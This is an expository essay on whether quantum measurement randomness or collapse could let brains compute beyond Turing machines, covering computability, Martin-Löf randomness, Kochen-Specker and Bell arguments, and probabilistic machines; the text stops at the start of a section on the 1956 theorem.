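# Whether Quantum Collapse and Quantum Randomness Let Brains Compute More Than a Turing Machine

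## Computability, randomness and quantum measurement: the background

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited memory and time. Alan Turing introduced it in 1936 and proved that no such machine can solve certain well-defined problems. Quantum mechanics, the physical theory of atoms and light, gives only the probability of each outcome for most measurements, and physicists know of no rule that determines which outcome will occur. Since brains are made of quantum matter, this raises the question of whether quantum unpredictability could let them solve problems that no Turing machine can.

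Turing mentioned quantum indeterminacy in a single sentence of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk broadcast in May 1951. His main argument rested on the universality of digital computers. With the right program and enough storage, a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine by working out what that machine would print, so if a brain is such a machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. The argument covers only machines "whose behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation". Turing admitted that nobody knew how to do the calculation for a brain, and added that the astronomer Sir Arthur Eddington had argued from the indeterminacy principle of quantum mechanics that no such prediction is possible even in theory.

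Turing did not answer Eddington's point. Later in the talk he brought in randomness for a different purpose, suggesting that a computer might seem to have free will if its behaviour depended on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He thought this would not help solve the main problem, which was how to program a machine to think.

Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* that the sentence about Eddington must refer to collapse, the change from a superposition of possible outcomes to a single one. In a 1953 letter, Turing told a friend that he was trying to devise a new version of quantum mechanics but was not succeeding. Hodges suspects that Turing wanted a predictable, computable account of collapse, which would have closed the gap in his argument about brains. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a few letters and recollections.

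The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose took the opposite course in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In a summary of the book, Penrose (1990) proposed that collapse is a real physical event involving gravity, that the law behind it will turn out to be uncomputable, and that conscious brains make use of it. He based his view that brains need such a law on Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof. He conceded that most physicists saw no need for a new theory. He also insisted that a process can obey an exact mathematical law and still be impossible for a computer to simulate, a distinction the whole debate depends on.

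### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, and the table determines what it writes there, which way it moves, and which of finitely many internal states it enters next. It may halt or run forever. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its own tape and follows its rules, much as an ordinary computer runs any program.

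A function on the whole numbers is computable if some Turing machine, given any n, always halts with the right value. An infinite sequence of bits is computable if some machine prints it bit by bit. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) compares two definitions of a computable real number. The modern one requires a program whose nth approximation lies within 1/2ⁿ of the number, while Turing's requires a program that prints the number's digits. Both definitions give the same computable numbers, including π, but digits make arithmetic awkward. For example, a machine adding 0.222… to 0.777… cannot safely print even the first digit of the sum, because a carry may occur arbitrarily late.

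Most real numbers are not computable, because programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Cantor proved in 1874 that no numbered list can include all the real numbers. This counting argument does not identify a particular uncomputable problem. The halting problem is one example, since no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then build a program Q that takes the text of any program p and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, Q loops forever, and if H outputs no, Q halts. Now suppose we run Q on its own text. If H outputs yes, meaning that Q halts, then Q loops forever. If H outputs no, Q halts. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

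(Hamkins and Nenu point out that this proof is not in Turing's 1936 paper, which concerned machines meant to run for ever. Stephen Kleene printed the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis supplied the name in 1958.)

If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. The hard part of the halting problem is confirming that a program never halts. Any finite set of cases is decidable, because some program contains the correct answers as a table, so the proof of undecidability rules out only a single method that works for all programs.

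In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing imagined a machine that could consult an oracle, an outside source of answers the machine could not compute. With an oracle for the halting problem, a machine could decide whether any ordinary program stops, but the usual proof of undecidability still shows that it could not decide this for machines with the same oracle. Turing wrote of the oracle only that "it cannot be a machine". *Basic interactive algorithms* (Gurevich, 2025) treats a coin toss as a call to an oracle, because something outside the program tosses the coin and the program receives the result. It treats quantum measurement the same way. The question is then whether the returned bits contain answers the program could not compute or only noise.

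### What "more power" could mean

Three different achievements go by the name of adding power to a computer.

Hypercomputation is reliably deciding a particular question, such as the halting problem, that no Turing machine can decide. A halting oracle would allow it.

Producing an uncomputable output is easier than solving an uncomputable problem. A device only has to print some infinite sequence that no Turing machine prints, and the sequence need not be known in advance or answer any question. A fair coin tossed forever produces such a sequence with probability 1. However, a theorem from the 1950s shows that fair coin tosses do not enlarge the set of questions a machine can reliably decide.

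Quantum computers may do certain tasks far more efficiently than ordinary ones, but as Hodges notes, the standard theory of quantum computing does not predict that they can go beyond what is computable. A Turing machine could complete the same tasks given enough time and memory.

The question about brains and quantum collapse concerns hypercomputation, the ability to solve problems that no Turing machine can solve. A brain that used quantum events only to produce unpredictable noise, or to finish a computable task sooner, would not have this ability.

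### Amplitudes, the Born rule and collapse

A quantum system with two distinguishable states is a qubit. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (Tomaz, Mattos and Barbatti, 2025) uses the ammonia molecule as an example. Its three hydrogen atoms form a triangle, and its nitrogen atom sits above the triangle ("up") or below it ("down"). The molecule can also be in a superposition of the two states. Physicists describe a superposition with two complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible measurement outcome. Their squared magnitudes add up to 1.

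Let the amplitudes be 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down. According to the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude, so a measurement finds the molecule up with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and down with probability 0.8² = 0.64.

The probabilities cannot be explained simply as ignorance about whether the molecule was already up or down. Suppose that, before measuring, an experimenter applies an operation that turns amplitudes a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 become 1.4/√2 and −0.2/√2, so the probabilities of up and down become 0.98 and 0.02. If the molecule had simply been up in 36 per cent of cases and down in the rest, the same operation would have given each result half the time. The signs of the amplitudes also matter. Amplitudes of 0.6 and −0.8 still give probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64 when measured directly, but 0.02 and 0.98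 after the operation.

Between measurements the amplitudes change deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation, so the present state and the forces acting on the system determine every later state. In a measurement, one outcome occurs and the amplitudes jump, say from 0.6 and 0.8 to 1 and 0, so that an immediate second measurement gives the same result. This jump is the collapse. The Born rule predicts the proportions of outcomes over thousands of identically prepared molecules very well, but it does not explain why a particular molecule turned out to be up.

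Tomaz and colleagues count this among the puzzles that make up the "problem of outcomes", which they separate from the question of why nobody sees everyday objects in superposition. Decoherence is a good answer to that question. Contact with the surroundings spreads the superposition over so many particles that its effects become unobservable. Tomaz and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds in ammonia gas at room temperature and pressure. But the molecule and its surroundings together are still in a superposition of both outcomes, so decoherence does not select one. Physicists disagree about what does. In many-worlds theories, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality. In hidden-variable theories, some further fact about the system determines the result. In objective collapse theories, the jump is a physical event with its own law.

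Simulating many particles by solving the Schrödinger equation already takes a great deal of computation, because the number of amplitudes grows exponentially with the number of particles. Penrose (2012) argued in *Foreword to A Computable Universe* that even a perfect solution would give only a set of alternatives and their probabilities, and that no further computing would predict the actual outcome. Here, "selection rule" means whatever determines the outcome of a given collapse, if anything does. If quantum physics has an uncomputable ingredient that a brain could use, it might lie in the amplitudes or in the selection rule, and Penrose's proposal puts it in the selection rule.

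### Random sequences

On the usual view, no rule selects the outcome; it is random. Whether a random sequence can be computable depends on what "random" means. Ordinary probability theory does not define randomness for a single sequence, because every infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, including all heads, has probability zero. The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf supplied a definition in 1966. Roughly, a sequence is random if no program can detect a pattern in it that fair tosses would almost never produce.

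The measure of a set of infinite bit sequences is the probability that fair coin tosses yield a member of the set. The set of sequences that begin with a given string of n bits has measure 1/2ⁿ. A test is a program that, for each n, lists finite bit strings, possibly without end, so that the set Uₙ of all sequences beginning with a listed string has measure at most 1/2ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to Uₙ for every n. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test.

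For example, to test for the pattern "every second bit is 0", the program lists, for each n, all strings of length 2n that have a 0 in each of their n even places. Fair tosses produce one of these strings with probability 1/2ⁿ, as the definition requires. Any sequence with the pattern is in every Uₙ and so fails the test.

Fair coin tosses give a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1. The sequences that fail a given test lie in Uₙ for every n, and Uₙ has measure at most 2⁻ⁿ, so together they have measure zero. Tests are programs, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. For any ε > 0, the sequences that fail test k can be enclosed in a set of measure at most ε/2ᵏ. Together, these sets have measure at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the set of sequences that fail at least one test has measure zero.

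No computable sequence is Martin-Löf random. If a program prints the sequence s, another program can list the first n bits of s for each n. The set of sequences that begin with those n bits has measure 1/2ⁿ and contains s, so these sets form a Martin-Löf test that s fails.

An endless run of fair tosses is therefore uncomputable with probability 1. An uncomputable sequence need not be random, however. If you insert a 0 after every bit of a random sequence, the result is still uncomputable, but it fails a test for randomness because every even place holds a 0. Only infinite sequences can be uncomputable or random in this sense, since a program can contain any finite sequence in full.

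### The physical Church-Turing thesis

The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and Alonzo Church put forward independently in the 1930s, is about human calculation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) formulates it, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate with paper and pencil by following finitely many exact instructions without any insight. The thesis implies nothing about what brains or other physical systems can do, though Toby Ord complains in *Hypercomputation* (2002) that writers very often cite it as if it did.

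Claims about physical systems need their own thesis, which has a weaker and a stronger form. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, named these "modest" and "bold". The modest thesis, as Copeland and Shagrir state it in *Physical Computability Theses*, is that every function computed by a physical computing system is Turing computable. In their statement, the bold thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any required accuracy, whether or not the system computes anything. The bold thesis implies the modest one, so a hypercomputing brain would refute both.

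They add a "super-bold" thesis, that every question about a physical system's behaviour is decidable, including whether it will ever repeat itself. This is false if a computer with unlimited memory can physically exist, because no algorithm can decide in general whether such a computer will halt. But even if the thesis is false, that does not give anyone a device that answers the undecidable questions.

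Randomness directly threatens the bold thesis. Church showed in 1940 that an infinite sequence that is random in his sense is uncomputable, so a physical source that could produce random bits without limit would produce a sequence that no Turing machine can. One might reply that a Turing machine can still calculate the probability of every finite run of bits, and that a simulation need do no more. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether a simulation must reproduce the actual sequence or only give the probabilities.

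Copeland and Shagrir disagree about the modest thesis. Copeland holds that a computer connected to a random source is a counterexample, given unlimited running time. Shagrir denies that the computer computes the sequence it prints. Shagrir seems to have the stronger argument, at least about hypercomputation, because a function has one fixed value for each input, whereas the same computer would print a different sequence if it were started again. They agree that all three theses are open empirical hypotheses.

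No general proof settles the question either. Robin Gandy argued in 1980 from very general physical assumptions that a machine can calculate only what is computable, but he restricted the argument to discrete, deterministic mechanisms. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, doubt that it works even for those. In any case, the argument would not cover a brain whose activity depended on collapse.

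The modest thesis is also difficult to apply to brains because it is hard to say what function a brain computes. The engineers who design a computer decide which of its physical states stand for inputs and which for outputs, but nobody has done this for a brain. Wolpert and Korbel (2025) show in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that many physical systems count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how an observer chooses to read their states. Anyone who claims that a brain computes an uncomputable function therefore has to specify the inputs, the outputs and how to read them from the brain's physical states.

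## Whether a sequence of measurement outcomes can be computed

Suppose an experimenter prepares a particle, measures it, records 0 or 1, and repeats this forever. Could a program print the same sequence? Only an infinite sequence can be uncomputable, and we can only ever record finitely many outcomes, so the answer has to be argued from physical premises and depends on which ones we assume.

### The probabilistic answer

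If the outcomes are independent and each follows the Born rule, the probability that some program prints the whole infinite sequence is zero, as it is for fair coin tosses. For the ammonia molecule, with probabilities 0.36 for up and 0.64 for down, the probability that the first n outcomes match a given infinite sequence is at most 0.64ⁿ. This bound is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ for n = 100 and goes to zero as n grows, so each sequence has probability zero. The computable sequences can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so together they also have probability zero. The same holds for any repeated measurement in which no outcome is certain.

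This result does not rule out a computable sequence, since whichever sequence occurs had probability zero. The argument also assumes that the outcomes are independent random events, which is very close to its conclusion. Experiments confirm that the outcomes have the frequencies given by the Born rule, but a computable sequence can have those frequencies too. Champernowne's sequence, for example, joins all bit strings in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on). Every block of n bits occurs in it with limiting frequency 1/2ⁿ, as in fair coin tosses, yet a few lines of code can generate it. *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness* (Calude and Svozil, 2008) uses this example to show that the fairness of each toss and the independence of the tosses are separate assumptions.

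Yurtsever (2000), in *Quantum Mechanics and Algorithmic Randomness*, asked how anyone could know that quantum outcomes do not come from a hidden pseudo-random generator, a program that expands a short starting string (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. If the seed were one megabyte (2²³ bits), an experimenter might have to record more than 2 to the power 2²³ runs to be sure of catching the generator repeating itself, which no laboratory could do.

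Some researchers have therefore tried to derive uncomputability from physical principles instead of assuming independent tosses. One argument starts from the Kochen-Specker theorem, and another from the principle that signals cannot travel faster than light.

### Outcomes that nothing fixes in advance

The outcomes might be computable if each particle already had a definite value for every possible measurement, and measuring it only revealed that value. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that this is impossible for any quantum system with three or more distinguishable states, provided that the value doesn't depend on which compatible measurements are made with it.

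For a three-state system, each direction in a three-dimensional space stands for a yes-or-no question about the system's state. An experimenter can ask the questions for three mutually perpendicular directions together, and exactly one answer is yes. Such a triple is called a context, and each direction belongs to many contexts. Non-contextuality means that any answer fixed in advance is the same whichever context the experimenter uses. Kochen and Specker found a finite set of directions for which no non-contextual assignment of answers gives exactly one yes in every context.

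The Kochen-Specker theorem shows that some measurement has no outcome fixed in advance, but it does not identify which one. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2012) point out in *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* that every measurement anyone actually makes could therefore still have a fixed outcome. They proved a stronger version that identifies particular measurements without fixed outcomes.

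Their proof begins with the directions a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (3, 2, 1) and supposes that both have the answer yes. Every direction perpendicular to either one then has the answer no, including (0, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to a, and (1, −1, −1), which is perpendicular to b. These two are perpendicular to each other and to (2, 1, 1), so (2, 1, 1) must have the answer yes. Continuing in this way through 24 contexts leads to the triple (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 0), (1, 1, 2), in which all three answers are no. That is impossible, so a and b cannot both have the answer yes. The same is true of any two directions whose overlap is more than 0 and at most 3/√14, or about 0.80. The overlap is the size of the amplitude for finding a system in one state after preparing it in the other.

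Now suppose that a has the answer yes because the experimenter prepared the system in that state, and that the overlap of a and b is between √(5/14), or about 0.60, and 0.80. The answer for b cannot be yes. To show that it cannot be no either, let d be the direction perpendicular to both a and b, and let c be the direction perpendicular to both b and d. Since a has the answer yes, d has the answer no. If b also had the answer no, c would have to have the answer yes, because the triple b, c, d needs one yes. But the overlap of a and c is also at most 0.80, so a and c cannot both have the answer yes. The question for b therefore has no answer in advance, and Abbott and colleagues call it value indefinite. *On the Unpredictability of Individual Quantum Measurement Outcomes* (Abbott, Calude and Svozil, 2014) reports that the result extends to every direction that is neither parallel nor perpendicular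 to the prepared one.

The 2012 paper turns this into a design for a random number generator. It uses particles whose spin, measured along any axis, can be +1, 0 or −1. The experimenter prepares each particle with spin 0 along the vertical axis and then measures its spin along a horizontal one. Quantum mechanics predicts +1 and −1 with probability one half each, and never 0. The overlap between the prepared state and each possible result is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so nothing fixes the result in advance. This holds for any angle between the two axes from 60 to 120 degrees, so the apparatus doesn't need perfect alignment, which no real apparatus has.

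Abbott and colleagues derive uncomputability from value indefiniteness by adapting a principle from a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Under this principle, if we can predict a result with certainty without disturbing the system, the result corresponds to something definite in the system. If a program could print the generator's endless output, running it would predict every result. Every result would then have a definite value beforehand, which the theorem rules out. The same reasoning excludes a program that correctly computes infinitely many of the bits, even if not all of them, along with their positions. Logicians call a sequence bi-immune if no such program exists for it.

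Bi-immunity is a stronger property than uncomputability. The sequence that records which programs halt is uncomputable, but it is not bi-immune, because an algorithm can list infinitely many programs that halt and so compute infinitely many of the sequence's bits.

The conclusion is also stronger than the probabilistic one, because it excludes computable sequences even as accidents. This strength comes from the principle about prediction and is a reason to doubt that principle. A fair coin could conceivably land heads forever without anything having fixed the results. As Abbott and colleagues apply the principle, an infinitely long coincidence of this kind would count as proof that the results were settled beforehand, because the principle requires only that a matching program exist, even if nobody could find it and it has no connection with the particles.

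The 2014 paper supports this doubt by describing an experiment that repeatedly shifts along the digits of an unknown starting condition, as a chaotic pendulum effectively does, and reads off one bit each time. Someone who can inspect only finitely many digits cannot reliably predict the results. Yet the sequence is computable for some starting conditions and uncomputable for others, so unpredictability alone does not imply uncomputability.

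### What happens without each assumption

Without the assumption of non-contextuality, the particle and the whole experimental arrangement could together fix every outcome in advance, as they do in Bohm's theory, described below. The sequence of outcomes could then be computable or not, depending on what fixes them.

The proof also relies on the eigenstate assumption that if a system is prepared in a certain state, a measurement of whether it is in that state has the fixed outcome yes. If this assumption fails, only the original Kochen-Specker theorem remains, and a generator might happen to make only measurements that have fixed outcomes.

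The measurement assumption is that each measurement has one real result. This is false in a many-worlds theory, so there is no single sequence of outcomes to call computable or uncomputable.

Without the principle about prediction, the individual results still have no values in advance, but a computable sequence could arise by chance. That leaves only the probabilistic answer.

The theorem also requires at least three distinguishable states, so it does not cover a qubit such as the ammonia molecule. Abbott and colleagues noted in 2014 that many quantum random number generators use two-state measurements, and left open whether a similar proof exists for them.

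### Computable outcomes and faster-than-light signals

The other argument concerns entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated however far apart the particles are. Suppose two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, share many entangled pairs, and each chooses a measurement setting for every pair. John Bell proved in 1964 that if each result depends only on local facts, the results cannot show all the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts. Experiments have found those correlations. A deterministic model can reproduce them only if the result on one side sometimes depends on the setting on the other. This influence does not change the frequencies that either experimenter sees, so Alice and Bob cannot send messages using the frequencies alone. If the outcomes were computable, however, they might be able to decode the influence and use it to send messages.

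Yurtsever argued that Bob could send Alice messages faster than light if long blocks of measurement outcomes were compressible with a probability that did not shrink to zero as the blocks grew. A string is compressible if a program much shorter than the string prints it. Bob would send a 0 by leaving his measurement axis alone, and a 1 by changing the axis at random throughout a block, which would supposedly scramble any pattern in Alice's results. Alice would read the message by testing each block for compressibility. No program can do this without error, but a noisy channel can still carry a message. Since faster-than-light messages are impossible, Yurtsever concluded that long blocks of quantum outcomes are almost never compressible.

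Yurtsever only sketched this argument and left a rigorous version to a manuscript in preparation. Shahbazi (2017), in *The algorithmic randomness of quantum measurements*, objects that Bob's channel is useless, because every string of N bits has probability 1/2ᴺ for Alice whatever Bob does. That calculation assumes independent fair tosses, whereas Yurtsever was supposing, for the sake of contradiction, that the outcomes had a hidden pattern. Shahbazi also objects, correctly, that Yurtsever never proves that Bob's scrambling would alter the pattern in Alice's string. A hidden program could produce Alice's bits regardless of Bob's axis and adjust only Bob's results to keep the correlations right.

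Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, instead gave an explicit procedure that doesn't assume quantum mechanics. Alice and Bob each have a box that accepts a setting, 0 or 1, and returns a bit. Suppose a program computes Bob's bit B(x, y, n) from Alice's setting x, Bob's setting y and the round number n. To reproduce Bell's correlations, at least one box's output must depend on the other person's setting in infinitely many rounds. Suppose Bob's does. If he knew the program, then in any of those rounds he could choose a y for which B(0, y, n) and B(1, y, n) differ, and his output would reveal Alice's setting.

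Bob can learn the program from rounds in which he and Alice use settings they agreed on beforehand, so that he knows x, y and the output. He searches a list of all programs that run within a certain time limit and adopts the first one that fits the data so far. After finitely many mistakes, he reaches a program that is always right. In the remaining rounds, Alice uses the bits of her message as settings, and Bob decodes them with his current guess. The boxes must not be able to predict which kind of round comes next, since otherwise they could behave differently in the learning rounds. Alice and Bob can compute a suitable schedule if they use more computing time than the limit allows the boxes, so they do not need true randomness.

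The procedure works only if Alice and Bob know some limit on the boxes' computing time, because no program can learn every computable function from examples. Bendersky and colleagues reply that physics limits how many steps a system of a given mass can perform per second. That limit applies only if the hidden mechanism is an ordinary physical system with a mass, which nothing guarantees. Bob also never knows when his guess has become correct, but he needs only a finite number of rounds, so if he is far enough away he will have the message before light from Alice could reach him.

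The result does not rule out deterministic models with uncomputable rules. Bendersky and colleagues note that such a model can match quantum theory exactly without letting Alice and Bob send messages. If the law of collapse that Penrose proposes is deterministic, it would have to be uncomputable. *Impossibility of memory in hidden-signaling models for quantum correlations*, a 2020 follow-up, shows that even boxes with uncomputable rules would let Alice and Bob send messages if the boxes could both influence each other secretly and remember earlier rounds.

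*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) proves that, for certain entangled pairs, incompressible sequences of settings lead to uncomputable sequences of results if signalling is impossible. The results are uncomputable even for a program that has the settings. *Algorithmic pseudorandomness in quantum setups* (Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) shows that when a computer chooses the settings, the devices can work out its program from earlier rounds, predict later settings and fake Bell's correlations without any entanglement. The 2017 theorem therefore gives uncomputable results only if the experimenters' choices are already uncomputable.

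### What selects the outcome

The source of any uncomputability depends on what selects the outcomes, and so differs from one theory to another.

In Hugh Everett's 1957 many-worlds theory, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, so nothing selects one. After n two-outcome measurements there are 2ⁿ records, each in its own branch. A short program can print all the records, so the collection as a whole is computable. The record in a single branch can be uncomputable, but only if the measurements go on forever.

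Tadaki (2025), in *An analysis of Wigner's friend in the framework of quantum mechanics*, defines a world as an infinite sequence of recorded results and uses the squared amplitudes to assign probabilities to sets of worlds. Tadaki doubts that Everett's theory can yield the Born rule on its own, and adds a postulate that our world is Martin-Löf random with respect to these probabilities. For measurements with uncertain results, this makes our record uncomputable by assumption. Without the postulate, a world in which every result is 0 has the same status in the theory as ours.

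In David Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions and the wave function guides their motion deterministically. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, describe a spin measurement on a particle whose wave packet is a symmetrical ball. The magnets send the particle up if it starts in the top half of the ball and down if it starts in the bottom half. A sequence of such results records which half each particle started in. Positions have infinitely many digits, so a deterministic theory can produce an uncomputable sequence if the initial positions are uncomputable in the right way.

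Bohm's theory usually includes a postulate that the initial positions are typical according to the Born rule. Barrett and colleagues ask what this could mean for the one universe that exists, since its initial state might lack a property that "almost all" initial states have. They propose a law that the initial configuration of all the particles is Martin-Löf random with respect to the Born probabilities. They prove that any computable series of measurements then gives a Martin-Löf random sequence of outcomes. If the experimenter repeats the same measurement on identically prepared systems, the outcomes are certain to have the Born frequencies in the long run. The series must be computable because someone who knew the exact positions could otherwise turn the magnets used to measure spin each time so that every particle went up.

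Klaas Landsman argues in *Bohmian Mechanics is Not Deterministic* (2022) that Bohm's equations of motion alone cannot produce such sequences. According to Landsman, quantum mechanics predicts that an endless run of fair quantum tosses will almost surely be 1-random, also called Martin-Löf random. In his view, something like a random draw must supply this property, which makes the theory indeterministic. Barrett and colleagues hold that a law can restrict the possible initial states without any process of drawing one. In both accounts, the uncomputability comes from the initial state, not from the equations of motion.

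Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber published the best-known collapse theory in 1986. In it, each particle spontaneously jumps to a narrow region of space about once in 300 million years, at a random moment. A measuring device contains so many particles that one of them jumps almost at once and settles the position of the whole device. The theory gives only probabilities for the outcomes, and these closely match the Born rule, so the sequence is uncomputable with probability 1. Penrose instead proposes that the choice of outcome is neither random nor computable.

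### Tests on finite strings

Real generators produce only finite strings. *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen, Dumitrescu and Svozil, 2010) compared strings of 2³² bits (about 4.3 billion) from quantum devices with equally long strings from software generators and the binary digits of π. Some tests, notably those that count how often short blocks of bits occur, distinguished the quantum strings from the others. This is weak evidence of uncomputability, because a slight bias in the hardware can make the block counts uneven, and a program can imitate that bias.

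No test of a finite string of outcomes can show that it is uncomputable, because a program can always contain the string. *Quantum Measurements Cannot be Proved to be Random* (Rogers, 2010) applies a known theorem that also rules out proving that a particular long string is incompressible. Suppose that for every number N there were a proof that some particular string has no program of N bits or fewer. We could write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one for a given N, and then prints the string. This program would need a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ N bits to specify N. For large N, that is far fewer than N bits, which contradicts the proof.

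Rogers concludes that nobody can prove that randomness exists in quantum mechanics. That is true of this strict kind of proof, but fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of n bits have a program shorter than n − k bits, so a string of fair tosses is very unlikely to be compressible by much. However, this reasoning already assumes that the tosses are fair.

Finite data can provide better evidence that a program produced a record than that no program did. The 2014 paper by Bendersky and colleagues considers two records, one known to come from a program and the other from a fair coin. A computer runs all programs for longer and longer until a program of length L reproduces the first kL bits of one record, which it then identifies as the computable one. The chance of a mistake shrinks in proportion to 1/2ᵏ, and a modified procedure tolerates random errors in up to about 21 per cent of the bits from the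 program. The guarantee depends on knowing that one record is computable. Otherwise, the search might never end, and a long search that finds no matching program does not prove that none exists.

### An output without a known use

If the outcomes are independent random events, or if the assumptions behind value indefiniteness are true, then an endless series of quantum measurements almost certainly produces a sequence that no program can produce. Calude and Svozil say that their result has no bearing on whether the bits could make a computer more powerful. Abbott and colleagues call their generator an "incomputable oracle" and speak of a form of hypercomputation, but they mean only that its output is uncomputable. They leave open what a machine with such a source could compute.

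Uncomputable sequences differ greatly in the information they contain. A machine given the sequence that records which programs halt could solve the halting problem by looking up the answer. The number Ω, which Gregory Chaitin defined as the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, contains the same information in a much more compact form. A machine given the first n binary digits of Ω could decide whether each program of up to n bits halts. Yet the digits of Ω are bi-immune and Martin-Löf random, as an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses almost certainly is.

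Neither bi-immunity nor apparent randomness shows whether a sequence contains answers to a problem or only noise. A quantum source may produce a sequence that no program can, but no one has shown that anyone could use it to decide a question that a Turing machine cannot.

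## Why random bits do not help a machine decide more questions

A probabilistic Turing machine is a Turing machine that tosses a fair coin at certain steps and uses the result to determine what it does next. Two runs on the same input can therefore give different answers, and one run may halt while another goes on forever. We need to define what it means for such a machine to solve a problem before asking whether it can solve more problems than an ordinary one.

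### When a coin-tossing machine computes a function

A probabilistic Turing machine computes a function f if, for every input n, it halts and outputs f(n) with probability greater than one half, where the probability is over the machine's own coin tosses. A machine that meets this threshold on most inputs but not all does not compute f.

The probability of a correct answer must exceed one half to rule out guessing. Suppose a machine ignores its input, tosses a fair coin, and prints "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. It answers each yes-or-no question correctly with probability one half, including every case of the halting problem. If one half were enough, this machine would count as solving every yes-or-no problem. Above one half, at most one answer can qualify for each input, because the probabilities of all the answers add up to at most 1.

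In *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013), Brattka, Gherardi and Hölzl found the same boundary for computations on infinite inputs. If each input has a single right answer and a program using random bits finds it with probability above one half, an ordinary program can find it too. This fails for any lower threshold. Their counterexample is the problem of telling whether an infinite sequence of bits contains a 1, which no ordinary program can solve because a 1 may still appear after any number of 0s.

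A user can get reliable answers from a machine that is right 51 per cent of the time by running it repeatedly and taking the most common answer. About 13,500 runs make that answer right 99 per cent of the time. The definition allows the margin above one half to shrink as the inputs grow, so the user may not know how many runs are enough. The simulation described next works even when the margin is unknown.

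### Following every branch

Suppose a probabilistic machine P computes f. An ordinary Turing machine, with no coins, can compute f as follows.

1. Start one copy of P on the input n. Whenever a copy is about to toss a coin, replace it with two copies, one that continues as if the coin had landed heads and one as if it had landed tails.
2. Run all the copies in turn, one step at a time, so that a copy that never halts does not hold up the others.
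3. When a copy halts after k tosses, add 1/2ᵏ to the total for its answer. This is the probability of that particular run of tosses.
4. Stop as soon as the total for one answer exceeds one half, and print that answer.

The procedure always stops. The probability of the right answer is the sum of the contributions from all the branches that give it. Since this sum is greater than one half, finitely many of those branches together contribute more than one half, and the simulator reaches them after a finite time. It never prints a wrong answer, because the total probability of a wrong answer is less than one half.

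Take a machine that tosses three coins on some input and then works on a yes-or-no question. It has eight branches, each with probability 1/8. Suppose they behave like this:

| Steps taken | Branch that halts | Its answer | Total for yes | Total for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | HHH | yes | 1/8 | 0 |
| 6 | HTT | no | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 9 | HHT | yes | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| 12 | THH | yes | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 15 | TTH | no | 3/8 | 2/8 |
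| 20 | THT | yes | 4/8 | 2/8 |
| 31 | TTT | yes | 5/8 | 2/8 |
| never | HTH | none | 5/8 | 2/8 |

After 20 steps the total for yes is exactly one half. The simulator has to continue, because TTT and HTH are still running and could both answer no, which would make a tie. After 31 steps the total for yes is 5/8, so the simulator stops. It doesn't need to determine whether HTH would have halted, which no general method could do.

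The machine does not have to toss a fixed number of coins. One that tosses until it gets heads has infinitely many branches, but it halts after k tosses with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the simulator needs only finitely many branches to pass a total probability of one half. The simulation requires only that every run that halts has used finitely many tosses. Carl and Schlicht (2013), in *Infinite Computations with Random Oracles*, studied idealised machines that can take infinitely many steps and read an entire infinite sequence of random bits before halting. For the most powerful of these, they proved that the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether random bits help.

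The coins do not have to be fair. If a machine takes its bits from measurements on the ammonia molecule, with probabilities 0.36 for up and 0.64 for down, the branch "up, down, down" has the weight 0.36 × 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.147. The results may also depend on one another, as long as a program can calculate the probability of every finite string of results to any accuracy. The simulator then rounds each weight down and improves the accuracy as it goes, so that a total passes one half only if the true probability does. *Degrees of Randomized Computability* (Hölzl and Porter, 2019) credits Levin, Zvonkin and Kautz with a theorem that any uncomputable sequence that is random for such a source contains the same information as some sequence that is random for fair tosses, since programs can convert each into the other. This argument does not cover a source whose probabilities are uncomputable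 numbers, because the simulator could not calculate the weights.

### The theorem of 1956

The result goes back to *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, a 1956 paper by De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro. It considers machines that read an endless tape of random bits and print a possibly endless list of items.

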